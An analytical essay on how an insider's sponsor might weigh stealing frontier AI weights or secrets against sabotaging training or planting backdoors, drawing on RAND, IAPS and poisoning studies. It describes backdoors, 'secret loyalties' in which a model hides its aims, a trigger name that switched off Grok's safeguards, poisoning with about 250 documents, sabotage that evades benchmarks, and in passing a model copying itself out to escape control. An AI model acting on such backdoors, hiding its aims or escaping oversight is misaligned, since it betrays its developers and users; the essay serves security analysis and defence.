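# Stealing AI model weights or sabotaging AI research: how attackers choose, and how the choice may change

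## Theft, sabotage and subversion at an AI developer

Frontier AI developers train the most capable AI models. An attacker who gets inside one can copy a trained model (weight theft), damage the developer's work (sabotage), or secretly alter a model so that it serves someone else (subversion). The attacker may be a distant hacker, a bribed employee or a trained agent, and the most capable attackers are states, so the subject draws on both computer security and the study of espionage.

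Suppose an engineer on a frontier training project answers to an outside sponsor, such as a rival company or a foreign intelligence service. The sponsor has to decide what to ask for. A copy of the model gives the sponsor something to use, a spoiled training run delays the developer, and a hidden change in the model's behaviour may help the sponsor only much later, if nobody finds it. Each request also puts the engineer at risk. If an operation exposes the engineer or the entry point, the sponsor loses access and anything the engineer could have supplied later. The sponsor's ranking of these requests depends first on what the project holds and where its people keep it.

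### What training produces

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights until the function predicts the text well. Programmers can't read the weights as instructions, but anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes the weights as the culmination of everything hard to assemble for an advanced model: computing power, data and improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that cost and, apart from chips, needs only the architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which an attacker might be able to infer from the weights themselves.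 The weights' size gives them some protection. They fill terabytes, so a developer can confine them to a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

Developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. A late checkpoint may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, but it hinders a saboteur because the developer can restart training from it.

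Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how for building better models, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a trick that makes a trained model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found them much harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable secrets are also among the shortest. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

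Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that stealing the weights means moving about 2 terabytes, while a single kilobyte, roughly a long paragraph, could hold a tenth of the most useful algorithmic secrets of the past month. (He calls this a difference of around a million times, but his figures give about two billion.) He also estimates that some 1,000 employees of a leading US developer have fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory, so they would not need to take any files.

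A copy of a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A sponsor may also get part of the model's ability without the weights or the methods, by training another model on its outputs (distillation), which may not require an insider.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security conventionally sorts attacks by which of three properties the defender loses: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and untampered with, and availability means that they work when users need them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this triad to AI. Its example of a breach of confidentiality is stealing weights. Planting a hidden behaviour in a model breaches integrity, and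 knocking out a data centre by flooding it with traffic breaches availability.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into model sabotage and model subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. Subversion makes the model work for the attacker. Its crudest form is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger and only then, for instance, writes insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model would pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative across all sorts of situations. They judge that backdoors are already feasible, and that current models lack the capability for secret loyalties but may acquire it in the near future.

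This division is useful but too narrow for a sponsor's purposes. Banerjee and Aarne leave out attacks on the training process, such as bugs that slow it down, although they consider them quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China. A sponsor who wants to hold back a rival would care about these attacks. Sabotage in the full sense therefore means any action meant to delay, degrade or destroy a developer's research, training or equipment. Within the triad, it can compromise integrity, for example by corrupting an experiment, or availability, for example by burning out a server hall.

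Sabotage and subversion can begin with the same act, since an attacker may tamper with training data for either purpose. They differ in whether the attacker wants the developer to keep using the model. Subversion is useful to the sponsor only if the model is good enough to pass its tests and reach customers. Sabotage can succeed even if the developer discards the model after three months, because the developer has still lost that time.

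### Hard cases

Some operations fit these definitions badly. For example, a thief might copy a rival's best model and publish it for anyone to download, in order to hurt the developer. The harm could be considerable. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. But the developer's staff, chips, data and unfinished research are unaffected, and work on the next model can go on, so this is weight theft with a hostile purpose rather than sabotage. It reduces the gap, which is the time by which one developer or country trails another in model ability. Because it does this for everyone, a sponsor in second place would give away its own advantage over whoever is third.

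A theft that slows the victim down because the victim discovers it is a less clear case. Strict security takes time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints on work from the middle of their five-level scale upwards, and at the top they list isolated facilities, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work on the protected methods. In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading US developer's weights in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and the developer tightens its security. The number of employees with access to the newest secrets falls from about 2,000 to 200. That would presumably slow progress, but the scenario is a poor guide to how much, because AI systems have by then taken over much of the research.

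The lockdown is a side effect of the weight theft, even if the sponsor welcomes it, because the thief did not intend to delay anyone. It would count as sabotage if the sponsor arranged for the developer to discover the theft in order to provoke a lockdown. Such a plan is conceivable but strange, since the sponsor would lose its agent and face a better-defended target from then on.

Finally, an attacker might copy a model and then delete the developer's own version, which ordinary data theft would leave in place. This is most simply described as weight theft followed by sabotage, and the two are worth weighing separately because the deletion adds less than one might think. Even the lowest of RAND's security levels includes backup and recovery tools, and training leaves a series of checkpoints. Unless the attacker reached every copy, the developer would lose only the time it takes to restore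 one. The deletion would also reveal the intrusion at once, so the sponsor, which already had the weights, would have given up its access for a short delay.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access who acts against the developer by choice, for pay or under coercion. An intelligence service or a competitor may recruit an existing employee, usually with money; Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, is the familiar example. It may also coerce an employee with threats, including threats against family members. Or it may plant its own agent, trained to be a strong candidate before applying for the job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe planting as costly but highly effective.

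Other insiders have their own motives. Ideological insiders act for a cause, and disgruntled ones act out of a grievance against their employer. Some of them are also recruited, since intelligence services look for people who are already inclined to help. Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, was open to recruitment because of her political views. But an ideological or disgruntled employee may also have no sponsor. Such a person chooses their own aims, and may want things that no intelligence service would pay for, such as a public scandal or revenge.

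An insider's rank matters as well as their motive. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a senior executive can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. A junior engineer lacks that authority but works directly with the training systems, data and weights, and attracts less attention.

An attacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password is still an outsider, because the employee hasn't chosen to take part, though the developer's logs may show the employee's name either way. The intruder may be in another country, out of reach of the police, and if the developer notices, the sponsor loses an entry point rather than a person. But the intruder may lack an employee's knowledge of the internal systems and the gaps in their monitoring. The distinction matters less to the defender, since measures against disloyal staff also reduce the risk from attackers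 who masquerade as staff, as RAND notes.

Algorithmic secrets can also leak through two groups outside the definition. Some employees talk too freely at conferences without knowing who is listening, and former employees, who no longer have authorised access, take what they know to their next job. Neither group is a likely source of the weights, which are too large to memorise.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

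A 2024 RAND report set out a scale that much of the field has since adopted. The scale grades attackers by the size of the operation they can mount, which RAND calls operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), and pairs each grade with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to withstand it. Each grade includes the capacities of the grades below it.

| Attacker | Team | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
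|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer means but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
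| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: the most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

RAND places insiders in its third category of attacker, OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, even though some of the measures differ. A developer at SL2 has not prepared for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. OC3 fits an employee acting alone better than one with a powerful sponsor. RAND lists recruitment and other human intelligence work among the skills of OC4 and OC5 operations, so an engineer working for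 a leading intelligence service is part of a much larger effort, and SL3 would not be enough to stop it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still uses the scale as a reference point for sorting adversaries, and AI companies cite it in their own safety policies, sometimes imprecisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", and notes that RAND gives no probability for its own term "likely". Dean sets the probability at 95%, so a developer has reached a given level for its weights if it has that chance of defeating the matching attacker's attempt to steal them in under two months. He also rates the protection of weights and of secrets separately, as do Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who imagine a developer that keeps its weights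 at the fourth level and its secrets at the second.

All these ratings concern theft. RAND put integrity and availability outside the scope of its report, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity. Some SL3 measures, such as requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, would presumably hinder a saboteur too. But even if a developer has made it hard for the engineer to copy the weights, the same engineer might still be able to ruin a training run or plant a backdoor.

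## What stolen weights are worth to a rival

A rival that holds a copy of another developer's model can run it, retrain it or pass it on. The copy is valuable only to the extent that it can do things that neither the rival's own model nor any freely downloadable model can do. Those extra abilities may be worth much less than the cost of training the model.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee discusses seven possible reasons for the theft. Two don't concern a rival: activists might publish a model because they believe all software should be open, and a model with aims of its own might copy itself out to escape its developer's control. The other five are public resale, insight into methods, misuse, sale to another state, and early use of a model the developer hasn't released. Some of these are much stronger reasons than others. A reader complained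 in the comments that resale and insight, as Banerjee presents them, are actually reasons not to steal the weights.

### Resale, insight, misuse and sale to a state

Banerjee thinks a rival would fail to make money by charging the public to use a stolen model. Serving a model to the public takes a large stock of chips, and the cost of each answer falls with scale, so a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices. He allows an exception for an unreleased model that performs better for its price than anything on sale. Even then, he expects the developer to win the customers back by releasing its own best model, though corporate bureaucracy might slow it down. Selling access would also expose the thief, because a developer can train its model to react in a peculiar way to a secret passphrase, then type that passphrase into the suspicious service. The argument about price is weaker for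 China, which has more chips and large AI companies of its own, but the risk of exposure would be the same.

Learning the developer's methods is a slightly better reason to steal weights. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little beyond the model's architecture. He makes an exception for a model that keeps learning while people use it, or that the developer has trained on its internal documents, because the thief could question the model about what it had learned. The same reader doubted this, arguing that a model's training data is unlikely to include a description of its own training methods. That is probably right for a model built for the public. But a developer that builds a model to help its own researchers has more reason to train it on internal code and notes, so the exception might apply to exactly the models a rival would most want.

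Misuse means running the model without its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor how customers use them. Someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away and use the model unmonitored. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, adds state hacking and points out that the Chinese military already uses American models whose weights are public. The availability of such models also weakens the case for theft. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for download), so theft adds only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best open one. In hacking, that difference is fairly large. Epoch AI, a research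 organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, roughly what developers spent on training a leading model in 2023. He doubts this figure because a buyer can wait a few months and download a similar model. He also assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would be interested. There are few of these, and a seller that was also in the race would be helping a competitor. Selling the weights makes the most sense for a criminal group, which has no chips and no use for the model.

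### Early use of an unreleased model

Developers test their models and use them internally for some time before release. Banerjee thinks stealing a model at this stage has decent value if it speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI has an internal model, GPT-8, that makes its AI research five times as fast. A thief who ran GPT-8 could speed up its own research too, which Banerjee thinks would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. If an unreleased model doesn't speed up research this way, he says, it may not be much more valuable than a released one.

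The case is stronger than the other four for two reasons. A rival can't download the model or open an account to use it, so theft is the only way to get it. And research is the one activity that improves every later model, whereas a model that writes good malware is useful only until the victims repair their systems. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that models that automate AI research or produce training data could help Chinese developers build their next generation of models.

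The factor of five is invented for the example, and a rival might not get all of it, because a figure like that reflects the developer's staff, tools and chips as well as the model. AI research consists largely of running experiments, which require chips, so a rival with fewer chips than the developer would presumably get ideas from the model faster than it could test them.

### A jump in ability and a faster rate of progress

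A simple calculation separates these two benefits. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that a rival is eight months behind the leading developer, that both are advancing at the same pace, and that copying the model and setting it up take two months. When the copy starts to run, it is two months old. The rival is then two months behind instead of eight, so it has gained about six months. A rival that was three months behind would gain one month, and a rival that was two months behind would gain nothing. The gain is the gap minus the delay:

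gain = gap − time to copy and set up

Eight months is, or recently was, a realistic starting point for the Chinese case. In 2025, The Cipher Brief cited expert estimates of seven to ten months.

The gain of six months is temporary if the rival only runs the copy, because the leader keeps advancing while the copy stays the same. Eight months after the theft, the rival's own laboratory reaches the level of the stolen model, and from then on the rival is eight months behind again, as it would have been without the theft. It has had six months' use of a better model than it could have built. That may be very useful to a hacking unit or an arms designer, but it does not change the rival's rate of progress.

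Suppose the stolen model is Banerjee's GPT-8, and the leader starts using it on the day of the theft. The leader then makes five months of ordinary progress every month, while the rival, without the model, makes one. The table shows how far the rival's own research trails in three cases, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months after the leader starts using the model | No theft | Copy makes the rival's research five times as fast | Copy makes it three times as fast |
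|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 24 |
| 12 | 56 | 16 | 36 |

After a year, the theft is worth 40 months of ordinary progress in the best case and 20 if the rival gets only part of the benefit. Both figures are far above the six months in the previous example, which is why a model that accelerates research would be the most valuable thing to copy. But even with the full factor of five, the rival ends up sixteen months behind, twice as far as when it began, because the developer was already progressing five times as fast during the two months the rival spent copying the model and setting it up. If the rival could also take up the developer's work exactly where the copy left off, it would trail by ten months. To overtake the developer, it would need a further advantage, such as having more chips or the developer choosing to slow down.

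The table also overstates what the stolen weights are worth, since a leader doing research at five times its old speed would soon have a better research model than the one stolen.

### Chips

A rival needs chips to run stolen weights. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, but the number grows with the number of copies, and a rival would want a great many copies for a research programme.

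One reply is that a state could reserve the stolen model for a few hundred analysts or hackers and leave everyone else with a domestic one. Another, from The Cipher Brief, is that Chinese companies could use the stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did when it transferred the reasoning ability of its own R1 model to smaller models. This would at least partly get round American limits on the sale of advanced chips. It would also be easier with the weights than through a customer account, because the thief could put any number of questions to the model and the developer couldn't cut off access.

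A thief who uses a stolen model to train a smaller one still needs chips, both to generate the training material with the large model and to train the smaller one. The smaller model also usually loses some of the original's ability. In November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so chips may become harder to get there. A lack of chips most limits automated AI research, the best reason for the theft, because that work needs chips both for the model and for the experiments it generates. A rival with modest resources could still run a stolen model for espionage or weapons work.

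### How fast a copy ages

Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines the results of many tests, gives an idea of how long a stolen model stays useful. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot made available for download on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap widely, so the two are roughly equal. A thief who copied GPT-5 on the day of its release would therefore have had a model that was not clearly better than one anyone could download for free eight and a half months later.

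The thief might steal again. Banerjee thinks an attacker may have only one chance, since the developer would tighten its security after a theft, but he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances, because security is hard. *AI 2027* depicts a single theft for a different reason, which depends on when AI begins to automate research. A rival can also keep a stolen copy up to date for a while by training it further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe in their study for RAND that improvements made after the main training run are typically cheap and can add a good deal of ability, so a rival with competent engineers could improve the model it stole.

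The model's ageing matters less if the rival wants it for one job. Six months is long enough to search an enemy's software for weaknesses, and the results remain useful after the model is obsolete.

### Open models as a substitute

The comparison between GPT-5 and Kimi raises the more general objection that a rival can get a model nearly as good without stealing one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

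Epoch's estimate that open models trail the leading model by an average of four months seems to be at the low end, partly because its test for catching up is lenient. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the comparisons when Epoch repeatedly resamples the test results. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the average gap grows to six months. The difference in scores also suggests a longer gap. It averaged 8 points, which Epoch likens to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

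Epoch gives two more reasons why its estimate may be too small. First, open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and estimates that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two, though it warns that its data are imperfect. Second, leading developers don't always release their most capable models, so the index can't include them.

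Open models change the earlier calculation because the gain from theft has to be measured against the best model the thief could have obtained lawfully. Suppose a state's own developers are eight months behind, but it can download a model that is only four months behind. If copying and set-up take two months, theft gains the state two months, rather than the six it would gain without the open model. On Epoch's stricter figure, it gains four. If the stolen model is still three months from release, the gain rises to between five and seven months, because no public model yet reflects those three months of progress. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why Banerjee sees little value in stealing released models and takes the theft of unreleased ones more seriously.

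The open models Kimi and GLM are Chinese, so the gap that Epoch measured also shows roughly how far Chinese developers trail on released models. Stealing weights would gain China a few months over its own companies' work.

### Distillation as a substitute

In 2026 American companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of obtaining American models' abilities by another route, distillation. The most detailed allegation is in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in February. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had trained their own models on the results. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on Claude's strongest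 abilities, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has a stake in these claims, because it competes with these companies and used the episode to argue for the limits on chip sales that it has long supported. It based its attributions on account data and network records that outsiders can't examine, though it says other companies corroborated them in some cases.

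The White House made a similar accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies on Anthropic's list, according to MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

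*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 article in The Straits Times, draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In them, researchers openly described distillation, which here means training a model on the answers of American ones. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. Distillation is not illegal, and Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that it is a standard technique, though they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The documents support the claim that Chinese developers learn from American models, but they don't show that the companies named by Washington ran covert campaigns on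 the scale alleged.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have a stake in the answer they give, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

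For a sponsor choosing what to steal, the great advantage of distillation is that it puts no agent at risk. If the developer notices, it closes some accounts, and the customer opens others. The consequences may become more serious, since the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions in July. But distillation yields less than the weights would. Even Kratsios conceded, in a passage that Asia Times quoted, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Distillation also works only on models that customers can already use, so it can't copy the unreleased model that would be most worth having. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely on distillation too heavily may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

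Defences against distillation could therefore make weights more attractive. Anthropic is working on ways to make its models' answers less useful as training material without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that succeeds, a rival that now uses fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers will have more reason to want the weights.

### Weights compared with algorithmic secrets

The knowledge of how to build such models is also worth copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights give a thief an ability it can use at once, with no further research. A secret method gives what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own equipment. They conclude that some secrets are in some respects more valuable than any single model.

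One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but every language model they trained afterwards would have been much more useful.

They also report that between 2012 and 2023, improvements in method halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. By that rough measure, a rival eight months behind in its methods would need about twice as much computing power as the leader to get the same result. Stealing all the methods it lacked would be like doubling its stock of chips. It would keep that benefit when it trained its next model, whereas in the earlier example the gain from a released model's weights had disappeared by the eighth month. This comparison somewhat overstates the value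 of stealing secret methods, because the historical figure includes published methods that a rival could have read about for free.

A stolen training method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a thief might sell it. Such secrets also lose value, some within weeks and others over years, depending on how soon somebody else has the same idea or a better one. It is also hard to show that good methods make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example because its models rivalled leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. But the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek reported covered only the final run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

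Whether a thief should prefer the weights or the secret methods behind them depends largely on what it already has. An intelligence service that wants a better hacking tool this year should prefer the weights. A large AI company that has plenty of chips and good engineers and is a few months behind the leader should prefer the methods, because its own work will soon match a stolen copy and it would gain little from one. The methods are also far easier to carry out of the building, by a factor of about two billion based on Dean's figures. That ratio doesn't measure their value, though, and someone still has to turn them into a model.

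A sponsor with an agent inside may be able to take both the weights and the secrets. Banerjee suspects that anyone capable of stealing the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets already. The two are worth more together than separately, because the rival can use the copied model while its engineers build the stolen methods into their own, which may be ready to replace the copy by the time it is obsolete.

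## What disrupting or altering a rival's training is worth

Sabotage delays a rival's model or makes it worse, but unlike theft, it does not give the attacker a model to run. It leaves the sponsor's own models, methods and chips as they were. Subversion is closer to theft, because a secretly altered model can do work for the attacker.

### How long a delay lasts

A developer that discovers tampering in a training run can go back to the last checkpoint from before the tampering, repair the fault and train again from there. It loses the training that it has to repeat, plus the time the repair takes:

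delay = (time of discovery − time of last clean checkpoint) + repair time

Suppose someone tampers with a training run on day 40, just after the developer has saved a checkpoint. The developer notices on day 60, spends ten days finding and fixing the fault, and restarts from the saved checkpoint on day 70. On day 90 it reaches the point it should have reached on day 60. The tampering has delayed the developer by 30 days, with 20 spent repeating training and ten on repair. In this illustrative example, the length of the delay depends largely on how soon the developer notices. If it had noticed on day 41, it would have lost only 11 days.

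The delay also grows if the developer can't tell when the tampering began. It may then restart from the day 20 checkpoint to be safe and lose 50 days. If the fault was in the training data from the start, no checkpoint is clean and the developer loses all 70 days. A fault that only slows training causes less delay, because the weights are sound and no training has to be repeated. If a hidden bug makes a run 10% slower for 100 days, the developer completes 90 days' work and loses ten days, plus the time the repair takes.

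These figures measure the delay to one model. They overstate the harm to the developer as a whole because its other chips and researchers keep working.

In the earlier example, a rival eight months behind a developer and advancing at the same pace came within two months by copying the developer's model. Delaying the developer by 30 days would bring the rival to within seven months and would not improve the rival's own model. If repairs took ten days, sabotage would have to go unnoticed for about 170 days to gain the same six months. Every other competitor would also gain on the developer without taking any risk.

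Sabotage has one advantage over theft, which is that the delay it causes can persist, while a stolen model becomes outdated. A developer that loses 30 days stays 30 days behind its old schedule unless it finds a way to catch up. It may recover some of the time, because its researchers keep improving their methods during the delay and can use what they learn in the next run.

### Damage that shows and damage that doesn't

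If a training run crashes or a server hall burns out, the developer knows at once and starts the repair, so almost all of the delay is repair time. That could be long if the developer has to replace scarce chips. Hidden degradation does more harm the longer it lasts. If nobody ever finds it, the formula can't be used because it needs a discovery date, and the harm is a worse model rather than a delay.

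A saboteur wants the damage to be large and hidden, as with Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. In AI training these aims conflict, because the saboteur wants to damage the model's capability, which is what developers measure most. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne consider model sabotage relatively easy to detect. Developers run benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and a noticeably weakened model will score worse than expected.

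Developers also have a record of the training itself. At each checkpoint they measure the loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The loss normally falls during training, so if someone damages the weights directly, the resulting jump stands out. Developers can then date the damage by testing older saved checkpoints until they find one that performs as it should, and restart from that one.

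These checks can miss sabotage. Banerjee points out in a blog post on AI integrity that an attack could harm a model's performance in real use without lowering its benchmark scores. Even when scores fall, the cause may be hard to find, because bugs and poor data also produce disappointing models. The developer may never suspect sabotage, which protects the saboteur's agent. The delay also lasts longer if the developer repairs the wrong thing or can't work out which checkpoint is clean.

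A more basic objection is that developers have the records they need but may not check them. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they were moving too fast to do so. In the example above, a developer that put off its checks until the run ended on day 100 would lose 70 days instead of 30. But haste mainly helps a saboteur who is content with modest damage. A hurried team might put small irregularities down to chance, but it is less likely to miss large ones, because a developer in a race has a strong reason to find out whether its new model is better than its competitors' before releasing it.

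### What an altered model could do for the attacker

Subversion could give the attacker a foothold wherever customers use the developer's model, and the developer would pay for the training, supply the chips and find the customers. But the developer would also keep its lead and revenue, so subversion is a poor choice for a company that wants to overtake a competitor. An intelligence service may not mind, because it can benefit from the customers' code and files whoever is ahead.

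Banerjee and Aarne's three forms of subversion differ in how feasible they are and how easily a developer could detect them.

| Form | What the altered model does | Feasibility | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | Leans towards one political side across many subjects | Least sophisticated of the three | Fairly easy, because the bias appears consistently |
| Backdoor | Misbehaves only when it meets a trigger | Already feasible | Harder, because the backdoor can stay dormant during tests |
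| Secret loyalty | Pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative | Beyond current models, possible in the near future | Hardest, because the model may hide its aims |

An ideological bias in a model could skew policy advice and intelligence assessments, and it is easier to find than to remove. Banerjee and Aarne note that a developer can rarely trace a bias to particular training examples, because a leading model learns from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and that people disagree about what a neutral model would say.

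There is little evidence that anyone has planted such a bias from outside. The best-known attempt is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had changed how models behave. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5% of chatbots' answers repeated disinformation. The researchers thought a lack of reliable sources on obscure subjects explained the few references to Pravda sites better than manipulation of the training data did.

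Backdoors could be worth more. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of the new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese operatives subvert a popular coding model so that it writes subtly flawed code for American projects. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to enter financial, military and industrial systems. The developer finds out nine months later. The discovery ends the attacker's advantage, but the victims have to rewrite years of work because nobody can tell the sound code from the flawed code.

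Banerjee describes the same scenario in his blog post but doubts it. A backdoor that affects all American code could trigger in so many situations that testers would quite plausibly find it before release. One that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only the projects that contain the phrase. A narrow backdoor might still satisfy an intelligence service that cares about a few particular targets.

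Another possible backdoor would remove the model's safeguards for anyone who knew a password. The attacker could then misuse the model much as a thief could misuse stolen weights, but without needing chips to run it. However, the developer could monitor what the model was doing, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on attacks through training data, rates this kind of backdoor as much less dangerous than a secret loyalty but possibly much harder to defend against.

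At least one released model appears to have acquired a backdoor of this kind, although Banerjee has given two accounts of what happened. The report he wrote with Aarne describes a deliberate attack on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In his blog post, Banerjee describes an accident involving Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had been trained on so many of Pliny's posts about evading safeguards that his name alone switched off its own. Banerjee adds that there is no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public code. The case suggests that public text can leave a working backdoor in a commercial model, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could create one deliberately.

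### What poisoning experiments have found

Researchers have studied backdoors mainly through data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because they train on so much text that an attacker could not practically supply even a small share of it.

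Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned documents matters. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

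The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

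But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker would usually want something more useful. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, they used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

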